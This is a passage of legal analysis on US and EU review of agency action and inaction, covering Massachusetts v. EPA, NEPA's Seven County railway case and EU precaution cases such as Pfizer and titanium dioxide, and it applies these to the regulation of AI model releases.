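Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA's Administrator to set standards for air pollutants from new vehicles. The duty applies when, "in his judgment", the emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The petitioners, led by the International Center for Technology Assessment, argued that carbon dioxide and three other gases met this test. The EPA asked for public comments in January 2001, received about 50,000, and denied the petition in September 2003.

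The EPA first argued that the Clean Air Act let it regulate local air pollution but not global climate change, as *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) recounts. It added that it would not regulate even if it had the power, because the science was still developing and the government preferred voluntary programmes. The agency also thought that rules for cars alone would be piecemeal and might weaken the president's position in climate talks with developing countries.

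### Massachusetts v. EPA

Massachusetts and 11 other states challenged the denial, together with cities and campaign groups. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the EPA in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

The challengers first had to prove standing, which requires an injury that the defendant helped cause and that a court order could reduce. Massachusetts owned coastal land that the rising sea was already covering. The EPA argued that American cars caused little of the warming and that growing emissions abroad would cancel out any cut. Justice Stevens answered that regulators usually reduce large problems in small steps. US transport produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, which he called a "meaningful contribution". He also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state protecting its own territory and Congress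 had created a right to challenge this kind of refusal.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, thought it was pure conjecture that limits on new American cars would save any of the state's coastline. He was right that nobody could trace the loss of a particular strip of beach to the lack of limits, but his test would have prevented almost anyone from challenging an agency over a harm with many sources.

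On the petition itself, Stevens held that greenhouse gases were plainly "air pollutants" under the act. The EPA could therefore decline to regulate only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. Foreign policy and a preference for voluntary programmes were not acceptable reasons, because they had nothing to do with whether the gases endangered anyone. Scientific uncertainty was acceptable only if it was too great for the EPA to make a reasoned judgment, and the EPA had to say so.

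Justice Scalia objected that section 202(a) requires regulation once the Administrator makes a judgment, but sets no deadline for making one. In his view, an agency could put off the question for ordinary policy reasons, as agencies do all the time. This is a strong reading of the text, but it would let an Administrator who disliked the act's policy put off the question forever without having to dispute the evidence.

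### When courts can review inaction

Courts treat a refusal to make a rule differently from a refusal to enforce one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma asked the FDA to stop the states from using drugs it had not approved for lethal injection. The FDA refused and explained why in a letter. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so it did not assess the explanation.

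Justice Rehnquist defended this presumption by arguing that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a court which cases deserve its staff and money. He also reasoned that an agency does not coerce anyone when it declines to act. Challengers can overcome the presumption if Congress has given the agency guidelines for enforcement. The Court left open whether they could also overcome it when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

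In *Massachusetts*, Stevens distinguished denying a petition for a rule from deciding not to take enforcement action. Denials are less frequent, more often involve questions of law, and require a public explanation. Courts can therefore review them, although he described this review as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The 1999 petitioners won mainly because the EPA had misread the statute. If the agency had accepted its authority and given a plausible scientific reason for waiting, it would probably have won.

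If an agency does not answer at all, a challenger can ask a court to compel action that the agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The Supreme Court sharply limited such claims in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmentalists argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires. The Bureau had to keep the land suitable for preservation, but it could choose how. By the same reasoning, a court would struggle to enforce a general duty to "keep AI safe" unless the law also required a specific action, such as evaluating each model before release.

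An agency can leave even a clear duty unperformed for a long time. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which two environmental groups accuse the EPA of refusing for 25 years to set standards for some types of incinerator.

An agency must answer a petition within a "reasonable time", but the APA does not set a number of days. Courts usually apply the factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors:

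1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health is at stake than when only money is.
4. The court considers what other work the agency would have to postpone.
5. It also considers who is harmed by the delay, and how badly.
6. It does not have to find that the agency acted in bad faith.

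The fourth factor often helps agencies, since they nearly always have other urgent work. But petitioners sometimes win. In 2009 the EPA agreed to reconsider its standards for lead dust in homes. It still had not proposed new ones in 2017, when the Ninth Circuit ordered it to propose a rule within 90 days.

### From the ruling to the finding

In 2007 the Supreme Court required the EPA to give a lawful answer, but it did not order the agency to regulate cars and again set no deadline. EPA staff emailed a draft finding to the White House that December, and officials there declined to open it. In 2008 states asked the D.C. Circuit to order a decision within 60 days, but the court refused.

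The EPA finally made the endangerment finding in December 2009, under a new president. It found that six greenhouse gases together endangered public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contributed to the danger. The first standards followed five months later.

| Step | Date | Years since the petition | How the process can fail at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups file their petition | October 1999 | 0 | The agency has no fixed deadline for an answer |
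| The EPA denies it and gives reasons | September 2003 | 3.9 | Courts are very deferential to a denial |
| The D.C. Circuit upholds the denial | July 2005 | 5.7 | Challengers may lack standing or the money to continue |
| The Supreme Court overturns the denial | April 2007 | 7.4 | The agency must answer again but need not regulate |
| The EPA makes the finding | December 2009 | 10.2 | Opponents can challenge the finding in court |
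| The EPA sets vehicle standards | May 2010 | 10.5 | A later administration can repeal them |

Industry groups and some states sued over the finding, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). The challengers argued that the EPA had delegated its judgment to outside bodies by relying on their reviews of climate research. The court answered that this was how science works, and that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom". The agency also did not have to state how much warming would be dangerous. OSHA had lost the benzene case for failing to find a significant risk, but section 202(a) requires only that harm can reasonably be anticipated. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the judgment.

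### The grounds for the 2026 rescission

In August 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, partly because it now considered climate science too uncertain. It relied largely on a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. The proposal drew more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The National Academies of Sciences submitted a report on the evidence that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare. A federal court held that the Department of Energy had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership when it set up the group of five scientists.

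The EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule. In the abstract of EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency instead determines that section 202(a) gives it no authority to respond to global climate change. Kranz and colleagues set out its main grounds:

- Section 202(a) covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.
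- The EPA must ask whether new American vehicles contribute enough to the harm on their own, and must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation at the same time. In 2009 it had treated danger as a separate, scientific question.
- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. The EPA now believes it never had that permission.
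- Regulation would be futile. The agency's modelling attributed 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 to US vehicle emissions. It argued that this would justify repealing the standards even if the finding stood.

The main legal objection is that the Supreme Court rejected most of this in 2007. The EPA replies that the Court interpreted only the term "air pollutant", which leaves the agency free to read "air pollution" more narrowly. But the Court had told the EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, which makes little sense if climate change cannot count as air pollution. On cost, the EPA relies on *Michigan v. EPA*, where the statute required the agency to decide whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary". Section 202(a) has no such words in its test for whether emissions are dangerous.

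The challengers have the better argument under existing precedent, which the D.C. Circuit has to follow. The Supreme Court does not have to follow it, and three of the four justices who dissented in 2007 are still on the Court, while all five in the majority have left.

The futility argument has a different weakness. Almost any source of a global problem looks trivial if an agency divides the problem finely enough. A fraction of a degree of warming worldwide could still do more damage than the standards cost. The EPA would have to compare that damage with the cost to show that regulation was not worthwhile, and Kranz and colleagues argue that it did not fully do so.

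Because the EPA switched to legal grounds, it told commenters that many of their points about climate science were now out of scope. The switch may also let the agency avoid the *Fox* duty to address its earlier factual findings, if a court agrees that the statute leaves it no choice. If the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading of the statute as the best one, a future administration could not restore the finding under section 202(a) without a new law from Congress.

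### The litigation in late 2026

Health and environmental groups sued on February 18, 2026, the day the EPA published the rule. Massachusetts and a large coalition of states and local governments followed in March. The rule took effect on April 20.

The challengers then asked the court to wait. They said the EPA had based its futility argument on modelling that it first revealed in the final rule, much as it had introduced a new way of estimating asbestos exposure after its hearings closed. Under the Clean Air Act, a court normally hears only objections raised during the comment period, so opponents of new material must first petition the agency to reconsider. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* lists four such petitions.

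By June the EPA had not answered these petitions. The challengers gave notice that they would sue over the delay unless it acted within 180 days, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF, allies file notice of intent to sue EPA*. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) covered the notice on June 16, so the period runs out in December. The agency's failure to answer could keep a court from considering the objections to its modelling.

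In July most of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the main case for 30 days because of the new analysis, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton, who supports the rescission, calls their reason trivial and accuses them of stalling. His *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) suggests that a slow case might give a new president the chance to reverse course in 2029. Delay also hurts the challengers, since the vehicle standards are gone in the meantime. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reports that in mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main written arguments. The case was still pending on November 19, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

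### A petition to examine an AI model

Suppose the biosecurity researcher asks a US authority to examine a new model, and the authority does nothing. A court would probably treat this as a refusal to enforce, which is presumed unreviewable under *Heckler*, unless an AI statute gave her a formal complaint route. A right to petition for an examination would oblige the authority to answer in writing, and a court could check that its reasons came from the statute. If the model's danger were the only test in the statute, the authority could not refuse merely because it wanted to help the developer compete abroad. But the car petitioners waited almost four years for their first answer, and a developer could release and replace several models in that time. If the developer had published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, nobody could recall every copy. To be useful, the right would need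 a deadline of days or weeks, after which silence would count as a refusal and she could go straight to court. She would still have to prove standing, and the developer would not owe her an explanation, only the authority would.

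## The Utah railway: environmental impact statements and their use as a model for AI

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires US agencies to examine the environmental effects of their own plans before acting, even if no one petitions them to. For plans with the most serious effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which researchers have often proposed as a model for assessing algorithms and AI. In a 2025 case about a planned railway that would carry oil out of Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to leave the content of these statements largely to the agencies.

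### From screening to decision

NEPA applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, including permits for private projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The agency first decides how much study an action needs. The counts below cover 192,707 reviews of projects funded by the 2009 economic stimulus law. Congress added the limits to NEPA in 2023.

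| Type of review | When an agency uses it | Stimulus project reviews | Page limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action is of a kind that normally has no significant effect | 184,733 (96%) | None | None |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is unlikely, or nobody knows | 7,133 (4%) | 75 | 1 year |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 841 (0.4%) | 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects | 2 years |

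A full statement normally goes through these steps:

1. The agency announces that it will prepare a statement and asks for comments on likely effects and alternatives.
2. It publishes a draft that compares the proposal with other options, including doing nothing.
3. The public and other agencies with relevant expertise comment on the draft.
4. The agency publishes a final statement with its responses.
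5. It issues a record of decision, which states what it chose and why.

Opponents usually cannot sue over a draft, or even over a final statement, until the agency has made its decision.

### What the courts made of NEPA

NEPA does not contain a general right to sue, so courts let challengers use the APA instead. An early D.C. Circuit decision, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), determined how demanding NEPA's duty would be. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had decided to weigh only those environmental issues that no other public body regulated. Judge Skelly Wright held that courts could make agencies follow NEPA's procedures and that the Commission had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm. The Commission also had to look for problems itself, and could not "sit back, like an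 umpire" and wait for opponents to raise them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) treated the ruling as a warning to every federal agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court later made clear in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that these procedures do not guarantee a good outcome. The Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort in a national forest. An appeals court had required a complete plan for reducing the harm and an analysis of the worst case. The justices unanimously rejected both requirements. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the area to lose all its mule deer, as long as it had followed the procedure.

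An agency that ignores its own findings can still lose in court. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, notes that courts sometimes use the harms revealed in an impact statement to strike down the underlying decision as arbitrary and capricious.

### The railway and the oil

The Uinta Basin in Utah produces a waxy crude oil. In May 2020 the Seven County Infrastructure Coalition, a group of Utah counties, asked the Surface Transportation Board to approve an 88-mile line connecting the basin to the national rail network. The Board held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments on its draft environmental impact statement. The final statement was 637 pages long, with about 3,000 pages of appendices, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*.

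The Board studied how building and running the line would affect water, sage grouse, noise and land use. It also estimated how many new oil wells would result from the railway, and considered some of the greenhouse gases from refining the oil. But it did not examine in detail how the extra drilling would affect plants and wildlife (the "upstream" effects), or how the extra refining would affect Gulf Coast communities that were already heavily polluted (the "downstream" effects). It approved the railway with conditions meant to reduce environmental damage.

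Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated parts of the statement and of the approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that more drilling and refining were foreseeable because the whole purpose of the line was to increase oil production. The court also held that the Board had to study the resulting environmental harm, even though it did not regulate wells or refineries, because it could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits.

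The Supreme Court reversed this ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that an agency's choices about how far to look and how much detail to include are mostly judgments of fact and policy, and that courts owe them "substantial deference" within "a broad zone of reasonableness". *Loper Bright* did not apply because the Board was using its discretion rather than interpreting a statute. The Board also did not have to study separate projects such as oil wells, even if they were foreseeable and would not exist without the railway.

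Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on a narrower ground. Railways are common carriers, so they cannot refuse freight because of what it is. In her view, the Board therefore could not lawfully reject the line over the oil it would carry, and it did not have to study effects it could not act on.

The Texas Law Review essay criticizes the majority for not making clear whether drilling and refining always fall outside NEPA or whether judges must accept an agency's decision to leave them out. Agencies may still choose to study such effects, according to Troutman Energy Report's *One Track Mind* (2025). The majority added that a defective statement does not always require a court to vacate the agency's approval.

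Kavanaugh was right that an agency has to limit which of a railway's consequences it studies, since they have no natural end. But the limit he set makes it easy for an agency to count a project's benefits and leave out its harms. If an agency counts the extra oil as a reason to build a railway, it should also count the damage from producing that oil.

### Length, delay and lawsuits

Before 2023, the average environmental impact statement was more than 600 pages long and took four to five years. Statements completed in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, although a median is not directly comparable with the older average. The railway's main text was more than twice the new maximum length, but its 3,000 pages of appendices would not have counted because the page limits exclude citations and appendices.

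The 2023 amendments let a project's sponsor go to court if the agency misses a deadline. Signal Peak Energy tried this in 2024 over the expansion of a coal mine in Montana, and the judge ruled that the company had sued too early. The judge also refused to let conservation groups join the case, because Congress did not appear to have designed the provision for them.

Litigation figures vary greatly with what researchers count:

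- John Ruple and Kayla Race examined 1,499 court cases and found that opponents litigated about 1 in 450 NEPA decisions.
- Michael Bennon and David Wilson looked only at selected major infrastructure projects that needed full statements. Lawsuits arose over 28 percent of them, and 89 percent of those lawsuits included a NEPA claim.

Both can be right, because most NEPA decisions are routine exclusions that nobody would bother to challenge, while a large pipeline or highway has about a one-in-four chance of a NEPA lawsuit.

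Environmental challengers have lost to agencies in all 18 NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided. That record is weak evidence of how challengers fare in other courts, because they had won all 18 cases in the lower court. The justices have almost never agreed to hear a case that challengers had lost.

### The withdrawal of the central regulations

For decades, agencies followed common NEPA regulations written by the Council on Environmental Quality, a small office that advises the president. The Council withdrew them in February 2025, effective that April, and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. The Council explained in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that its power to bind other agencies had come from a 1977 executive order, which President Trump had revoked.

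The Council received about 108,385 submissions, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique comments. It answered the substantive points in writing but made no changes in response. The Council had concluded that it lacked legal authority, so a comment about the regulations' practical value could hardly have changed the result. The EPA's greenhouse gas rescission was similar in this respect.

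The statute still applies, but each agency now follows its own procedures, many of which date from mid-2025. One of the common rules they lost covered rare disasters. The Council adopted it in 1986 to replace a requirement for worst-case analysis, and it required agencies to discuss catastrophic effects, even unlikely ones, if credible scientific evidence supported the discussion.

Congress has also moved to shorten reviews. On December 1, 2026, the House sent President Trump a broad permitting bill (Geman 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). The bill would tighten NEPA timelines, and critics fear that narrower access to the courts would weaken scrutiny (Jones 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Both clean energy and fossil fuel advocates supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster (Gearino and Lavelle 2026, *Permitting Bill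 Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*).

### Do statements change projects?

Kavanaugh wrote that NEPA had left the country with fewer and more expensive railways, airports, wind turbines and data centres. He also thought that fear of lawsuits made agencies write ever longer statements. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, likewise criticise lower courts for enforcing the law too strictly. The best figures supporting this criticism are Bennon and Wilson's, which show that large projects face a real risk of being sued, but not how many projects NEPA stopped or whether those projects should have gone ahead.

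*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* objects that the Court cited no evidence for these claims. According to the essay, officials often would not look for environmental damage unless required to, but when they find it, they regularly choose a less harmful design or add protections. David Adelman and colleagues (2025) call it a myth that federal permitting causes most project delays. They also found that agencies now prepare about 90 percent fewer impact statements a year than in the 1970s. Agencies may be redesigning projects to stay below the threshold for a full statement, a benefit that counting statements would miss, or they may have become better at avoiding the paperwork.

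Neither side's figures show whether environmental impact statements improve decisions. Finding out would require comparing similar projects with and without statements, or at least tracing how plans changed between the draft and the approval. The Board attached environmental conditions to the Utah railway, but it might have done so without a statement. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, titled its report *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses*. The essay's account of how officials behave is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a company that wants to launch a product.

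### Algorithmic impact assessments

In 2018, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues proposed in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* that public agencies assess their automated decision systems much as they assess environmental effects. They wanted affected communities to be able to judge whether a system was acceptable at all. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* also describes NEPA as a useful precedent, because the law gave affected communities and environmental scientists a role, so that lawmakers did not have to become experts on every pollutant.

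Canada put a version of this idea into practice in 2019. Its directive on automated decision-making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using a system, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as expert review and a human making the final decision. But the department answers the questions itself, and the directive does not require it to publish a draft for comment. A person who is refused a benefit can challenge the refusal, but has no separate right under the directive to contest the assessment. If a department's wrong answer put its system in too low a level, outsiders might notice and still have no direct way to correct it.

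*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) considers what would happen if the law required private firms to produce assessments. The people who build a system know the most about it, so a firm has a lot of freedom to decide what to examine, and a regulator depends on its good faith. An assessment can still produce a record of design decisions and the reasons for them, which regulators could use later even if the firm changed nothing at the time. Selbst suggests that regulators study when development naturally pauses, since firms can hand over information at those points. For a frontier developer, these might be the end of training, the end of dangerous-capability testing and the launch meeting.

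AI systems also change more than railways do. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) takes environmental impact statements as a model but argues that AI documentation has to be updated continually. A developer might improve a model's tools a month after release, and an unrevised assessment would then be out of date.

### An impact statement for an AI model

NEPA covers a private project only when a federal agency funds it, permits it or otherwise has substantial control over it. If a developer can release a model without federal permission, there is no federal decision for an agency to assess. A separate law would have to create a duty to assess the release, and could place it on a regulator or the developer.

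NEPA's comparison of alternatives would transfer well to AI deployment decisions. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone with several steps in making a biological weapon. A justification modeled on NEPA would compare full release with at least three other options: limiting advanced biology functions to vetted users, waiting three months for better safeguards, and not releasing the model. NEPA also requires agencies to consider the environmental harm of doing nothing. For an AI model, this would include the benefits people lose while they wait, such as help with medical research.

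A developer could still rig the comparison by stating its purpose narrowly, because NEPA only requires an agency to consider alternatives that meet the purpose of the proposal. If the stated purpose was "to release the model in September", a three-month delay would fail automatically. If it was to give scientists better tools, both the delay and the vetted access would remain options. The biosecurity researcher would therefore benefit most from seeing a draft, while she could still object to the stated purpose or suggest another option. A two-year process would be useless for models that developers replace within months, so the comment period might have to be a few weeks.

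Indirect effects are harder because much of the danger from a model would come from other people, such as a criminal who misuses it or a company that builds an unsafe product on it. Kavanaugh's reasoning could let a regulator leave these out as separate activities, although they may be the main reason for having an assessment. Sotomayor's approach suits AI better because it depends on whether the decision-maker could act on the effect. A regulator with power to restrict a model because of misuse would have to study misuse. But a developer can always restrict its own model, so the same test would put almost no limit on the effects it had to study. The law would need to name the effects that matter, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, including attacks by people who modify the model after release.

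*Methow Valley* also has different consequences for regulators and developers. A regulator that found a serious danger in a model and approved it anyway would have to defend that choice under the APA, but a developer with only a duty to disclose could publish the same finding and release the model the same day.

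## Antibiotics in animal feed: how EU courts review precaution and complex science

In the Utah railway case, the US Supreme Court told judges to leave technical choices largely to the agency. EU courts also defer to public authorities on complex science. But the EU's precautionary principle lets an authority act before scientists have established a risk, so the courts have had to decide how much evidence the authority needs. The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states, banned the practice, although the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002.

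### The evidence on virginiamycin

Farmers had used virginiamycin for more than 30 years because low doses made animals grow faster on less food. Doctors did not give it to people, but two related drugs could treat dangerous hospital infections. The bacteria causing those infections were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, so the related drugs might become the last resort.

In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002, Spanish text), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, described the concern that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the antibiotic virginiamycin and that this resistance would spread to bacteria in people, which would then survive related human drugs too. Researchers had already seen resistance in treated animals, but both sides accepted that nobody had proved the later steps. Specialists broadly agreed that doctors' overuse of antibiotics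 was the main cause of resistance in people.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. Its state veterinary laboratory had found a resistance gene in bacteria from animals, and the same gene had appeared in bacteria that infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory conceded that there was no serious risk yet, because Danish doctors did not use the related drugs, but warned that doctors might need those drugs later.

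The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition to assess the Danish evidence. In July the committee answered that Denmark had no new proof that resistance transferred to people and that its data did not justify an urgent ban. French doctors had used one of the related drugs for decades, and virginiamycin in feed had not made it less effective. The committee shared the general worry about resistance in livestock, but it wanted measurements of how much resistance spread from animals before anyone made a full risk assessment. It was confident that no harm would appear in the meantime.

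Days later Denmark circulated a new experiment in which the resistance gene had passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The committee said in one sentence that the experiment added no new information. In December the Council banned virginiamycin and three other feed antibiotics, left another four on the market, and told the Commission to review the ban by the end of 2000. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. In June 1999 the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, because its president held that economic interests could not outweigh public health.

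### The rules in Pfizer

Pfizer argued that the Council had tried to eliminate all risk and had acted for political reasons. The court agreed that an authority may not demand zero risk, since nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm. Nor may an authority act on a purely hypothetical risk, which the court described as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). But the authority does not have to prove that the harm is real or serious, because if it had to wait for that proof, it could never use precaution to prevent the harm.

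A precautionary measure must therefore be based on a risk that the available data adequately support, even if they do not prove it. Under the court's approach, independent experts assess how likely and how serious the harm is, as thoroughly as the time allows. The political authority then decides how much risk society should accept. The experts' advice does not bind that authority, because experts have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate.

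To reject the advice, however, the authority must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It must also examine the experts' reasoning carefully and impartially. According to the court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the authority in this case could depart from the committee's view only to protect health.

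The Council met this standard partly by relying on much of the committee's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. It also relied on three studies of the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans. Several international and national bodies, including the World Health Organization, had already recommended phasing out growth-promoting antibiotics. The committee had found no immediate risk in Denmark, but the Council had to consider the whole EU. The court also stressed that resistance is virtually irreversible, so if the Council waited for measurements and the committee turned out to be wrong, it could not restore the drugs' effectiveness.

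Segnana thinks the court was right to separate expert advice from political responsibility. This makes sense here because the Council and the committee disagreed mainly about whether to wait, which is not a purely scientific question. But the court applied its rules more leniently than it stated them. It held that the committee's one-sentence dismissal of the rat experiment was not a proper scientific opinion because the committee gave no reasons. It still let the Council rely on the experiment, because the Council already knew enough about the subject. In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had never given an opinion on it.

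### From a microscope to a merger

The court upheld the ban under the test of manifest error of assessment, under which EU judges overturn a complex technical judgment only if the error is plain. On its own, this test would let almost any decision stand, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had already added safeguards in a small customs dispute.

Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for its chemistry, biology and geology departments. Customs later demanded 31,110 Deutschmarks in duty. The university would have been exempt if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument, but the Commission decided a Philips model was equivalent. It relied on a group of experts and admitted that it always followed their advice.

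In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed discretion on technical questions, but reasoned that this made procedural rights more important because judges could not redo the technical work. The Commission had to examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the university, and give adequate reasons, and it had failed on all three points. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough about the sciences involved, the university had no chance to explain what it needed the microscope for, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

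In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice set out how judges should check evidence. The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made equipment for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. The Court held that judges must check whether such evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and can support the conclusion. The Commission's evidence failed this test (Agence Europe, 2005). Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues concluded in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* that the lower EU court would in practice have the last word on disputes about evidence in merger cases. EU courts have since applied the same test to scientific decisions.

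EU law treats missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate faults. The Munich decision lacked reasons because the Commission did not explain why the two microscopes were equivalent, so the university could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake. An EU court can raise this fault even if the challenger does not, and the authority may be able to cure it by making the same decision again with a proper explanation. In Tetra Laval, the Commission explained its prediction at length, and clearly enough for the judges to see that the evidence did not support it. An authority can cure that fault only with better evidence or a different decision.

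### Pesticides that may harm bees

The EU's rules for approving pesticides include the precautionary principle. Member states may apply it when a product's risks are uncertain, under a clause that the European Court of Justice (2019) quoted in a case about weedkillers. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, after the EU's food safety agency identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer, which made two of them, objected that the Commission had acted without enough new science or a complete risk assessment.

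The General Court rejected Bayer's challenge in 2018, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). The Commission had already approved the insecticides, so it had to show that they no longer met the conditions for approval. But it could do so with new studies that raised serious enough concerns, without waiting for a full assessment.

On the same day in 2018, the General Court largely annulled similar restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it compared with doing nothing. An authority acting on precaution needs less proof of danger, but it must still consider the effects of its own measure.

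### The density of titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, medicines, foods and toys. In 2016 a French health agency proposed that the EU classify it as presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee chose a weaker category, "suspected", and the Commission adopted this in 2019 for powders containing at least 1 percent very fine particles. Manufacturers and users sued, and in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH* (2022) the General Court annulled the classification.

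The committee had relied heavily on an experiment known as the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed titanium dioxide developed tumours. Cells in the lungs normally clear away inhaled dust. If the dust takes up too much space, this process breaks down, and tumours may result from the overload itself. The committee therefore had to check that the rats' lungs had not been too full for the results to be useful. It knew the mass of the particles and worked out how much space they occupied:

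volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used a density value for separate particles. But the particles in the experiment tended to clump together, and clumps contain gaps, so they are less dense and fill more of the lung. At 4 mg per cubic millimetre, roughly the density of the solid material, 40 mg of titanium dioxide in a rat's lungs would occupy 10 cubic millimetres. In clumps with a density of 1.6, it would occupy 25. The committee could therefore have judged the overload acceptable when it was much too high. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* explains that the General Court called the committee's conclusion implausible and found a manifest error, which the Commission had repeated by relying on the committee.

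France and the Commission appealed, arguing among other things that the judges had substituted their own scientific assessment for the committee's. In February 2025, an Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules, recommended overturning the annulment (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). The Advocate General agreed that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review.

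The Court of Justice also partly agreed, but it upheld the annulment that August. Its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), explains that the General Court should not have decided whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because this required a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. The Court of Justice also accepted that one study can be decisive, as long as the experts consider the other evidence.

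The distinction is narrow but workable. If the committee had discussed clumping and explained why it still preferred the higher density, the judges would have had to defer much more. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line over the seatbelt surveys in State Farm. A court limited in this way can identify a missing factor without being able to determine the right density. The EU's chemicals appeal board, which includes technical experts, can examine scientific reasons more closely in the cases it hears.

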